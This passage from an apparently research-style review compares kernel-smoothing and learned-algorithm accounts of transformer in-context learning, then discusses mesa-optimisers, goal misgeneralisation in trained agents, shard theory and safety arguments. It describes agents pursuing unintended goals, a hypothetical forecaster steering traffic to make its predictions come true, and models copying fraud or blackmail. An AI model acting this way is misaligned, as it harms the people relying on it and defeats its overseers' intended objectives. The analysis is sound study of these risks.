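Turnbull and Simon's results with kernel machines show that generalisation can be transient without competing circuits, since a kernel machine with a fixed kernel has no circuits. They also call generalisation an underfitting phenomenon, which implies that every network would memorise with enough training. The results of Raventós and colleagues are evidence against this when the number of training tasks, M, is large. In their smaller networks, the training step at which predictions were closest to ridge regression grew in proportion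 to about M^0.47. Above about 1,000 tasks, this relationship no longer held, and predictions kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, even when the team trained the networks for four times as long.

The networks' learning rate fell during training, so they might eventually have turned back under other conditions. A limit on capacity would still explain both the break in the pattern and the higher thresholds of larger networks, neither of which follows from the statistics of the tasks. The kernel account seems to explain well why transformers learn the general rule first, while the circuit account better explains whether and when they abandon it.

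### Trained networks as kernel machines

A theory of kernel machines might apply to transformers because, under some conditions, a trained network is one. Domingos's theorem is very general, but its kernel depends on the whole course of training. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, allows a stronger statement. If training barely changes a network's parameters θ from their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

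f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the list of gradients with respect to the parameters. This is a linear function of θ, so training on squared error amounts to kernel regression with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

For a transformer, x and x′ are whole prompts. The kernel is known before training begins, so the theory can predict what the network will learn and in what order. The approximation requires very wide layers, suitable starting weights and small training steps, so that each parameter moves too little to change the gradients much.

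The main objection to the kernel view is that useful networks learn features. Their internal vectors change substantially during training, and the gradients change with them. In the Markov chain experiments, attention to the previous symbol appeared abruptly, and the vectors that identify a chain gradually separated into clear clusters. A kernel fixed at the start cannot describe these changes. Domingos's kernel can, but only because it incorporates them, so it can predict little in advance.

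Feature learning also affects how much data a network needs. Turnbull and Simon's transformer began memorising 256 tasks in eight dimensions within about 19 million prompts. Their network with fixed features needed more than ten million prompts to begin memorising eight tasks in four dimensions. They accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their transformer experiment suggests the order of learning may carry over to transformers even though the speed does not.

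*Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) identifies another benefit of attention by comparing transformers with plain feed-forward networks that received the whole prompt as one long vector. Both improved with more training tasks, but only the transformers improved with more examples in the prompt. Turnbull and Simon's theory suggests a reason, since a longer prompt contains more information but learning to use it requires many more training prompts.

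Abedsoltan and colleagues then gave the feed-forward network an extra input, an attention-like summary of the examples with no learned weights, and the network also began to improve with longer prompts. One suitable summary is a kernel smoother with weights of 1/distanceᵈ, which needs no bandwidth and approaches the best possible prediction as the number of examples grows. So a transformer may average over the prompt in a fixed way and then use learned layers to process the result. Calling the whole network a kernel machine over its training prompts would obscure the difference between these two steps.

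### Rescaled outputs

When the outputs in a prompt are much larger than in training, transformers tend to predict values that are too small. A smoother over training tasks would do the same, because its estimate always lies within the convex hull of those tasks. This may explain the failures, but it is only an inference, since the relevant experiments used different networks and were not designed to test it.

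The evidence is mostly against the smoothing explanation for networks trained on a wide range of tasks. Naim and colleagues' transformer did better on steep lines than the average of its training tasks would. Goddard and colleagues tested their models on tasks whose weight vectors were shorter or longer than 1, which rescales the outputs by the same factor. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more generalised to shorter weight vectors, although every training task had a length of 1. Given many accurate examples of a task with a length of 0.5, a smoother over the training tasks would converge on tasks of length 1 and predict outputs about twice the correct size.

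Goddard and colleagues report this success only for lengths below 1. A smoother over training tasks would fail both above and below 1, so the pattern fits better with a network that has learned a fairly general rule but cannot produce outputs larger than those rewarded in training.

The smoothing explanation is much more plausible for networks trained on few tasks, since their predictions already match the training-task average on familiar scales. If a prompt follows one of the training tasks but with every output multiplied by ten, the average should favour whichever training task extends farthest in that task's direction, which may not be the task that generated the prompt. Finding this specific error in a network trained on 64 tasks would be strong evidence that it smooths over them.

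## Rules over unfamiliar symbols and longer inputs

An approximate method can look almost as good as an exact one when the answer is a number. The difference is easier to see in tasks with discrete symbols. A correct procedure for sorting a list, or for checking whether two symbols match, works for any symbols and at any length. Resemblance to earlier cases often helps little and can mislead. For example, the parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so all of a string's closest neighbours have the opposite parity. A kernel smoother with a narrow bandwidth would therefore get every new string wrong, even if it had seen all the others.

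### Rules and exemplars

Exemplar-based generalisation classifies a new item by comparing it with known examples on all their features, much as a kernel smoother does. Rule-based generalisation uses only the few features needed to explain the labels. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test, called partial exposure, in which the two lead to different answers. Suppose red circles and red squares are "dax", and blue squares are "fep". Under the simplest rule, only colour matters, so a blue circle is a fep. People typically answer this way. An exemplar-based learner is undecided, because a blue circle shares its shape with the red circles and its colour with the blue squares.

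Least squares and a kernel smoother also give different answers here. Red and circle are coded as +1, blue and square as −1, and the labels dax and fep as +1 and −1. A Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1 gives the blue circle a score of 0.06, almost undecided. Least squares puts a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on shape, so it gives −1, a clear fep. A linear fit is therefore enough to produce a rule-based answer.

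Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers two versions of this test. In the first, they trained the network on the three combinations with fixed labels, so it had to store the labels in its weights. The network then answered entirely by the rule. In the second, they trained the network to learn labels from its prompt, using sequences that favoured neither strategy, and then put the three combinations in the prompt as examples. The network chose the two labels equally often. This was not random guessing, because the prompt also contained a third label.

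The behaviour in the second version only loosely resembles a smoother's. To keep the labels balanced, Chan and colleagues showed the equivalent of the blue square twice as often as the other examples. With this repetition, the smoother above would put 64% of its weight on "fep", compared with 47% if every example appeared once. But they report the same pattern of results with and without the repetition.

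A language model with 70 billion parameters behaved differently, partly following the rule. The team gave it colour and shape words with nonsense labels, and compared its answers with a control in which both features predicted the label equally well. The control was needed because the model tended to go by colour anyway. Compared with the control, the model relied more on whichever feature was predictive. Smaller models did so less, and one with a billion parameters was almost purely exemplar-based.

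Adding layers or attention heads to the small transformers did not have this effect, but training them on prompts that required the rule did, and they then applied it to held-out sequences. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many rule-like patterns, which only larger models pick up. The experiment shows that training data can change how a transformer generalises from its prompt, but it does not show that text caused the change in the language model.

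### Unseen variable names

A harder test uses symbols that were absent from training. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies template tasks, in which each input fills in the placeholders in one of several patterns. In one example, the network has to predict the output of a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1, then prints one of them. Variable names are lower-case in the training programs and upper-case in the test programs. The transformer's error on the new names fell as the number of training programs grew, though it needed a great many for such a simple rule.

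The team proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any set of such patterns, as long as no input fits two of them. It needs plenty of training data, in which no name is much more common than the others. The proof relies on a kernel regime, where training changes only the last layer and leaves all the other weights at their random starting values. In the limit of infinite width, this training is the same as kernel ridge regression, with each whole training string as one input.

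A method based on similarity to training strings can handle new symbols, and the simplest template task shows how. This task labels pairs of equal symbols +1 and pairs of unequal symbols −1. Suppose the training data contain AA, BB, AB and BA, along with many other pairs, and the test string is CC.

1. For a fully connected network, which has no attention, similarity depends only on the positions where two strings agree. CC agrees with none of the training strings anywhere, and neither does CD, so the network cannot tell them apart. The team proved that these networks fail however much data they receive.
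2. Attention also compares positions within the same string. The transformer's kernel therefore depends on which positions hold equal symbols, and renaming the symbols does not change that.
3. As a result, CC has almost the same similarities to the training strings as any other equal pair. Kernel ridge regression then predicts roughly the average label of the training strings that follow the same pattern, which is +1.

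So an average over training cases can follow an abstract rule if its measure of similarity ignores the symbols' names. Success on unseen symbols is good evidence against a predictor that compares the symbols directly, but weak evidence against the view that the network is a kernel machine over its training data, because the network in the theorem is one. The theorem does not cover networks that learn features, as practical networks do, but the same reasoning helped in practice. Adding one trainable number to each attention head made equal symbols easier to detect, and the networks then needed about a tenth as much data.

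Transformers do worse when the answer is an unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained networks to copy their input and tested them on symbols missing from the training data. The error grew as the embedding, the vector for each symbol, gained dimensions. They explain this with a theorem about the start of training. Learning to copy A, B and C changes the weights in those symbols' directions, which in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to the direction needed for D. Adding a second trainable number per head fixed the problem. The problem probably arises less often in language models, because even a new variable name usually consists of tokens that appeared in their training text.

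### Modular addition

These tests compare only inputs and answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised these, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

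The trained network adds a and b in four steps:

1. The embedding represents each number as a point on a circle, using cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does this for five frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points through the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. In effect, this rotates the point for a by the angle for b.
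3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number would score 0.998. With the network's five frequencies, equally weighted, the scores are 5 and about −2.

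The evidence for this algorithm is strong. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cut the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value.

But the experiment provides little evidence about performance out of distribution. The test pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers, chosen in the same way as the training pairs. The learned algorithm works on every pair of numbers up to 112, but the network has no embeddings for larger numbers, so it can't process them.

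A kernel machine can learn the same task if its kernel adapts. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with fixed random features, including infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel, do not show grokking on modular tasks. In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), a kernel machine repeatedly adjusted its kernel to the features that mattered most for its predictions. Its accuracy on unseen cases rose rapidly from near zero to 100%, and the features it learned had the same kind of structure as those in neural networks. Success on this task therefore seems to depend on whether the model learns its features, not on whether it is a kernel machine or a neural network.

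### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the result seems less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems such as 226 − 68 and traced which parts of each network affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers to the final position. The feed-forward layers in the second half then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons in each of these layers account for most of this computation.

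Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the input numbers is even or falls within a certain range. It takes several patterns together to give the answer. For instance, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and one more pattern could determine which. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

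The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the problems it applied to, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the relevant neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support.

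Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by rotation, much like the network for modular addition.

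To test the representation, they took GPT-J's internal vector for a number from one problem and inserted it into another, then measured how much this raised the score of the first problem's answer. The original vector raised it by 8.34, a helix fitted to the vectors by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. At the final position, a helix for the sum a + b also reproduced much of the effect of the model's own vector. But they could not find the step that combines the helices for a and b, and they acknowledge that the models may use other methods besides rotation.

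The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that reads the circle with a period of 2 will respond to every even number, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. The descriptions differ on whether the neurons carry out one coordinated calculation or add up many loosely related clues. The helix is good evidence of an organised representation, but we would need to know the missing step to settle the question.

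The models' addition is not exact. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%. The method may also change with larger numbers, because GPT-J's internal vectors jump abruptly at 100. Both studies used numbers short enough to fit in one token. Models that split numbers into single digits have to combine the digits, and might learn a method closer to written addition. All the models date from 2021 to 2024 and are weak by current standards, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

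### Longer inputs

Testing on longer inputs distinguishes a general procedure from a large collection of special cases, because longer inputs always exist. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a criterion based on this. A transformer captures a task if, after training on inputs up to some length T₀, it needs only about C·log(T/T₀) new examples to stay accurate at length T, for some constant C. Each doubling of the length then requires about the same number of new examples. They chose this over a stricter test that allows no new examples because even a correct method may need slight adjustment at greater lengths.

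They trained transformers on six tasks:

| Task | Starting size | Captured? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it | 50 | Yes |
| Sort a list of numbers | 50 | Yes |
| Detect a three-letter pattern in a string | 50 | On average, but not in every run |
| Find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network | 10 | No |
| Find the smallest cut that separates two points in a network | 10 | No |
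| Recognise strings that follow a grammar | 10 | No |

Copying, the operation an induction head performs, reached lengths of up to 10,000 tokens, 200 times the starting length. That is a demanding test, although no experiment can show that a model captures a task at every length. The failures are harder to interpret because the tasks that failed started from smaller inputs, and those on networks of points also used a different training schedule.

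Davidovich and Ringel offer a partial explanation based on computing time. In one regime of their theory, an infinitely wide transformer is a kernel machine over its training inputs, and evaluating its kernel takes time that grows roughly as T³. The transformer therefore cannot capture a task that needs much more time than that. Under a further assumption, the limit falls to about T² and also applies to networks that learn features.

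This limit accounts for the failure on grammar, but finding the shortest path takes only about T·log T steps, well within the limit. How the models produce their answers may matter more. The sorting model makes a separate prediction for each item in the sorted list, so it gets more computation as the list grows. The shortest-path model must produce its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, even though longer paths need more steps in sequence.

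Earlier work that Davidovich and Ringel review fits this explanation. Transformers with standard training often fail to extend parity or addition to longer inputs, but writing out intermediate steps can help. Researchers have also conjectured that transformers extend a task to longer inputs when a simple program in RASP-L, a language based on transformer operations, can solve it.

### Real procedures with a limited range

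A network can therefore learn an algorithm that works only over a limited range. An eight-digit pocket calculator runs an addition algorithm but cannot add nine-digit numbers. Failure on a much longer input does not show that a network only memorised or averaged cases. Even a network that succeeds on unseen symbols may have learned a method that fails at some lengths.

The copying task shows how a correct rule can fail as the input grows. Suppose an attention head scores the matching token 8 higher than every other token. After the softmax, the match gets e⁸/(e⁸ + T − 1) of the weight, where T is the number of tokens. This is 98% for 50 tokens but only 23% for 10,000, because thousands of small weights add up. Davidovich and Ringel call this attention dilution and give it as a reason for allowing some extra training. Raising the score difference from 8 to about 13.3 would restore the 98%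 weight at 10,000 tokens without changing the rule.

Before that correction, the head behaves almost like a pure copying rule at 50 tokens and mostly like a broad average at 10,000. Its weights are the same in both cases, so the best description of a network can change with input length.

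## What either view implies about goals

Kernel smoothers and least squares fits both make predictions from examples, and predicting an outcome is not trying to bring it about. Training might still give a model an objective, which would then affect its behaviour far from the training data.

### Two meanings of "mesa-optimiser"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well on the training objective. If the resulting network also runs a search of this kind, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses is its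 mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work well in training.

The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. They use a separate term, behavioural objective, for the goal an observer would infer from everything a system does.

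The main example of failure in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" fit this training equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects. This would be goal misgeneralisation whether or not the agent searches internally.

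Von Oswald and colleagues borrowed the term "mesa-optimiser" for something weaker, the procedure that fits a linear rule to the sequence so far. Its mesa-objective is the squared error of that fit. They call this a "concrete toy model" of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) went further and called next-token prediction a gradient-based mesa-optimiser, but added that the team had not really studied language models.

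*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) counts a single gradient step as mesa-optimization. It proves that, under a condition on how the training sequences begin, a one-layer linear transformer learns to take one such step towards the least squares solution. The step recovers the true process behind the data only under a stricter condition, so a mesa-optimiser in this weak sense can be bad at its own objective.

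### Does least squares have a goal?

Whether a network that fits a line to its prompt is a mesa-optimiser in the strong sense depends on how it does the fitting. If it uses the closed formula, it searches through no alternatives. Like the bottle cap, it relies on optimisation that people did beforehand, in this case the mathematicians who derived the formula. If it takes many gradient steps, it moves through a series of candidate rules, each better than the last. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimisers because they do this, so the network arguably counts as one too. A single step from zero is a borderline case.

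It is less clear that any of these networks represents an objective. The layer that von Oswald and colleagues built calculates the direction that reduces the squared error, Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ, but never the error itself, and this formula is fixed in its weights. To reduce the absolute error instead, the layer would need the sign of each yᵢ − w·xᵢ, which linear attention cannot compute. By contrast, a programmer can make a chess program play to lose by changing how it scores positions, without changing its search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, so there may be no settled answer for borderline cases.

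For safety, what the objective is about matters more. These procedures compare rules for data already in the prompt, not outcomes in the world. Suppose a model forecasts traffic and drivers use its forecasts to choose their routes. A system that aims to reduce its future errors might issue forecasts that make traffic easier to predict. Least squares would not, because its calculation doesn't include anything that happens after the forecast. The closed formula and a long run of gradient descent also give the same forecast, so whether the network meets the strong definition makes no practical difference on this kind of task.

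The inner objective need not come from the training objective either. Davis (2024), in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, points out that a line fitted by least squares does not contain a representation of squared error, and that a loss function implies nothing without the data. A transformer that fits a new line to every prompt contains more than a line, but the point about data still applies. If the weights and noise in the linear test-bed are normally distributed and training minimises absolute error, the best prediction is the median of the possible outputs instead of their mean. The two are equal for a normal distribution, so the ideal network would use ridge regression whether it was trained on absolute or squared error. Its inner squared error would therefore reflect the distribution of the data, not the training loss.

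### Can a smoother pursue a goal?

A smoother over examples of goal-directed behaviour contains no search or objective, but it can still act as if it had a goal. In the maze example, let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let type be +1 for doors and −1 for other objects. The two training examples are a red door, which the agent should approach (score 1), and a blue object that is not a door, which it should ignore (score 0). The table shows the scores from a least squares fit and from a Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1 for the two unfamiliar combinations. The least squares fit has an intercept and uses the smallest weights that match the examples.

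| Predictor | Red object, not a door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoother, colour values doubled | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Least squares, colour values doubled | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If colour and type count equally, neither predictor favours red objects over doors or doors over red objects. If the network represents colour twice as strongly, both predictors favour red objects, the smoother by a wider margin. This is an unintended goal in the behavioural sense, and it comes from the features rather than the prediction method. Knowing that a model is a smoother would therefore not reveal which goal it appears to pursue.

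Averaging can also destroy purposeful behaviour. If half the examples steer left around a tree and half steer right, their average steers into the tree. Language models largely avoid this problem because they average probabilities instead of actions. The model gives "left" and "right" half the probability each, writes one of them, and can build on that choice in the text that follows.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

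*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. Direct optimisation works on the problem at hand, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. Amortised optimisation uses many solved problems to learn a function from problems to solutions, then applies it to new problems. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many uses that each take little.

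One of Millidge's readers illustrates the distinction with a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is direct optimisation, while training the language model on those scores so that its first answer is good is amortised optimisation.

Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ in safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function generalises, and he expects its behaviour out of distribution to "concentrate around previous behaviour". He thinks advanced AI will probably combine the two, as people do. AlphaGo already did so in 2016, choosing moves with a search that used learned functions to suggest moves and judge positions.

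In-context learning has features of both amortised and direct optimisation. Training amortises learning across many tasks, but fitting a line to the prompt solves the problem at hand. Millidge mentions in-context regression as a possible early case of a direct optimiser inside an amortised one. The layer that Xue and colleagues studied seems to have been a mixture of the two, relying less on corrections suited to its training data as the number of iterations grew.

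Millidge also doubted that powerful search would fit inside a single pass through a network, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and little room for branching. Another reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. Millidge noted that a search could extend over many passes if the model reads back its own output. Leading models now write long reasoning before they answer, so this possibility matters more than it did in 2022.

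### The argument from smoothing

The smoothing account suggests a reassuring argument:

1. A network's outputs are averages over similar training cases.
2. In a new situation, its behaviour therefore follows the nearest training situations.
3. So it is unlikely to pursue an unintended goal coherently far from its training data.

No published work seems to make this whole argument. Domingos's theorem comes closest to step 1, but the kernel machine it describes need not compute an average. Step 2 resembles Millidge's view, although he argues from amortisation rather than kernels. Step 3 is an inference that goes further than he does, since he names misgeneralisation as the main remaining risk of amortised systems.

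Step 2 has little support without step 1. A line fitted to the pairs 1→3, 2→5, 3→7 and 4→9 is a learned function, and it predicts 101 at 50, far from any output in its data. A function that generalises badly can also produce outputs unlike any in its data. Millidge also argues that networks improve predictably with size, so their generalisation should be predictable too. One reader replied that these trends describe performance on familiar data and may not hold for unfamiliar data.

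Even if step 2 is true, it may not be reassuring, because the network measures similarity using features it learned, and people may not know which ones. In the maze example with colour doubled, the training case nearest to a red object is a red door, so the agent goes to the wrong place even though it follows its nearest training case exactly.

A smoother can also copy harmful behaviour. Millidge's argument for safety assumes that the training data make unsafe outcomes improbable. Internet text includes plenty of fraud, threats and blackmail, and a perfect smoother fitted to it would reproduce them in situations like those where people used them. Many of those people were pursuing long-term goals, so the copied behaviour could be coherent too.

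Finally, a smoother may be one part of a larger system. Suppose the four pairs record the payoffs of actions of sizes 1 to 4, and a program searches for the action with the highest predicted payoff. The Gaussian smoother with a bandwidth of 1 predicts 7.96 for an action of size 4 and 9.00 for one of size 50. The program therefore ranks 50 above every action in its records, as it would with a straight-line fit. So the program can choose an action outside the range of its records even though smoothing keeps the predicted payoffs within the range of the recorded ones.

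Davis considers this kind of system a more likely danger than an agent that emerges inside a network. He imagines a system that learns how its actions affect a bank balance and searches for actions that increase it. If theft and fraud increase the balance, the system will do more of both. The learned function would be generalising as its designers should expect, and their mistake would be choosing the wrong thing to measure.

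### Shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards. Past rewards form each shard, which is active mainly in contexts similar to those where the rewards occurred. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, writes that "loss functions chisel circuits into networks". On this view, the training signal shapes a model without becoming its goal.

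A reply to Davis's post illustrates Turner's position with an agent that would get a high reward for taking a drug but never took it in training. There is no particular reason to expect the agent to want the drug later, even if it finds out about the reward.

Millidge interprets shard theory as a theory of amortised agents, which repeat and generalise behaviour that earned rewards in the past. That is close to the smoothing account, but once a context seems familiar, a smoother copies past behaviour, while an active shard could in principle plan. If it did, similarity would determine which values apply, and a learned procedure would determine how to act on them. Ching and colleagues' construction for regression has a similar division.

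The maze agent might therefore find clever new routes to red objects in anything that looks like a maze, and ignore red objects elsewhere. Shard theory is compatible with a version of step 2 but not with the conclusion in step 3, because an unfamiliar situation that contains the right trigger is enough to activate an unintended value. Firm predictions are hard to make without knowing which features act as triggers.

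### The argument from learned algorithms

The other account suggests a more worrying argument:

1. Training can produce procedures that work beyond the training data.
2. A procedure of this kind may contain an objective.
3. So competence and an unintended goal can carry over together to new situations.

Step 1 has experimental support, mostly from small networks and over limited ranges. Steps 2 and 3 come from Hubinger and colleagues. They expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in new situations, because it calculates its behaviour from that objective. But they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

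The evidence for step 1 does little to support step 2. The procedures that researchers have found in networks fit lines, add numbers or copy tokens, none of which requires an objective about the world. These findings weaken the argument that networks cannot learn to optimise anything, but they do not show that training tends to produce goals.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favour search. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training supplies P bits and there are N possible situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whichever situation arises, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

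(P − f(x))/N + x

If every bit of search takes c bits of training, so that f(x) = cx, this equals P/N + x(1 − c/N). More search is then worthwhile whenever N is greater than c. If c is 1,000, for instance, there must be more than 1,000 situations.

The model probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because it assumes situations have nothing in common. A network that learns useful features in one situation can use them in others, so it does not have to divide its training so thinly. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy model with questionable assumptions. They thought mesa-optimisers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

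Step 3 also requires the model's skill to extend to situations where the intended and unintended goals differ. If the learned procedure breaks down on unfamiliar inputs, as small transformers do on steep lines, the agent will fail to achieve either goal. But the two goals can differ even when the task is no harder. Painting the doors blue does not make a maze harder to navigate, and researchers have since trained agents that pursue the wrong goal in much this way.

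### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that training searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. He contrasts this with the view that networks merely fit curves. His evidence includes the network that learned modular addition. He accepts that researchers have rarely found such clear programs, and that nobody has explained how gradient descent could find them efficiently.

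Furman does not discuss goals, but his hypothesis could support step 2 when combined with another argument from Hubinger and colleagues, that a search procedure can be a compressed form of complicated behaviour. For a long enough maze, a method for solving any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn. If training favours short programs, a network might learn to solve mazes in general after training on only one.

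This inference has several problems. A short program can be very hard to find, as another reply to Davis's post illustrates with noisy sparse parity. In this task, the answer is the parity of a few fixed positions in a long string, and a small proportion of the training answers are wrong. The rule is short, but the computation needed to learn it grows very quickly with the number of positions it uses. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that gradient descent may not reach a search procedure unless partial versions of it already improve performance. They also expect limits on running time to favour stored rules of thumb over search. Finally, a preference for short programs does not imply a preference for programs with goals, since the method for modular addition is short and has no goal.

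A third reply to Davis suggests that search is so useful in chess that it would be surprising if a network played very well without looking ahead. This is plausible for chess, where training makes it clear what counts as winning. For a model that learns from varied text and rewards, the same argument would be a reason to expect planning, but we could not infer from it what the plans are for.

Furman also raises a difficulty for any strict definition of a mesa-optimiser. A network's weights can change gradually from those of one program to those of another, perhaps with no exact point where the first becomes the second. Being a mesa-optimiser could then be a matter of degree. One way to measure that degree would be to find a candidate objective inside the network, alter it, and see whether the network's plans change to match.

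## How trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes trained agents that fail in much the same way. The agents were not transformers, and they learned simple video games by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely.

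### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to its goal, because the coin is often on the agent's path anyway. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the standard agent died or got stuck less often.

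A smoother that copies actions from the most similar training moments would keep moving right, because the reward was usually in that direction. A learned procedure for reaching the end of the level would do the same. Langosco and colleagues learned slightly more by letting the agent walk through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. So the agent was not heading for the positions with the highest estimates. It may have been copying the usual action or following a fixed rule to move right.

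Another of their experiments resembles the red-door example. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. As in the red-door example, a kernel smoother and a least squares fit would both make this choice if the network represented colour more strongly than shape, so the result does not distinguish between them.

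In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening them. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed its inventory. This seems more like a response to anything that looks like a key than a plan for opening chests.

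Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to go right and miss the coin. Both accounts can explain this improvement. A smoother with a narrow bandwidth would rely mostly on the few levels with a randomly placed coin, and a learned rule would have to fit those levels. A smoother that averaged broadly over all the levels would still have favoured going right.

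*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and it did far worse than an agent acting at random. An agent that had learned to work out the order from its rewards would have stopped following the partner, so this one had probably learned only to follow.

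Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of ability.

### A prompted model that asks needless questions

Shah and colleagues also tested a language model with fixed weights, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, after asking the user for the value of each unknown. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

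This has the same structure as the earlier test with coloured shapes, in which the examples cover three of four combinations:

| Turn | Is a value still unknown? | What the examples show |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Ask |
| Later | Yes | Ask |
| Later | No | Answer |
| First | No | No example |

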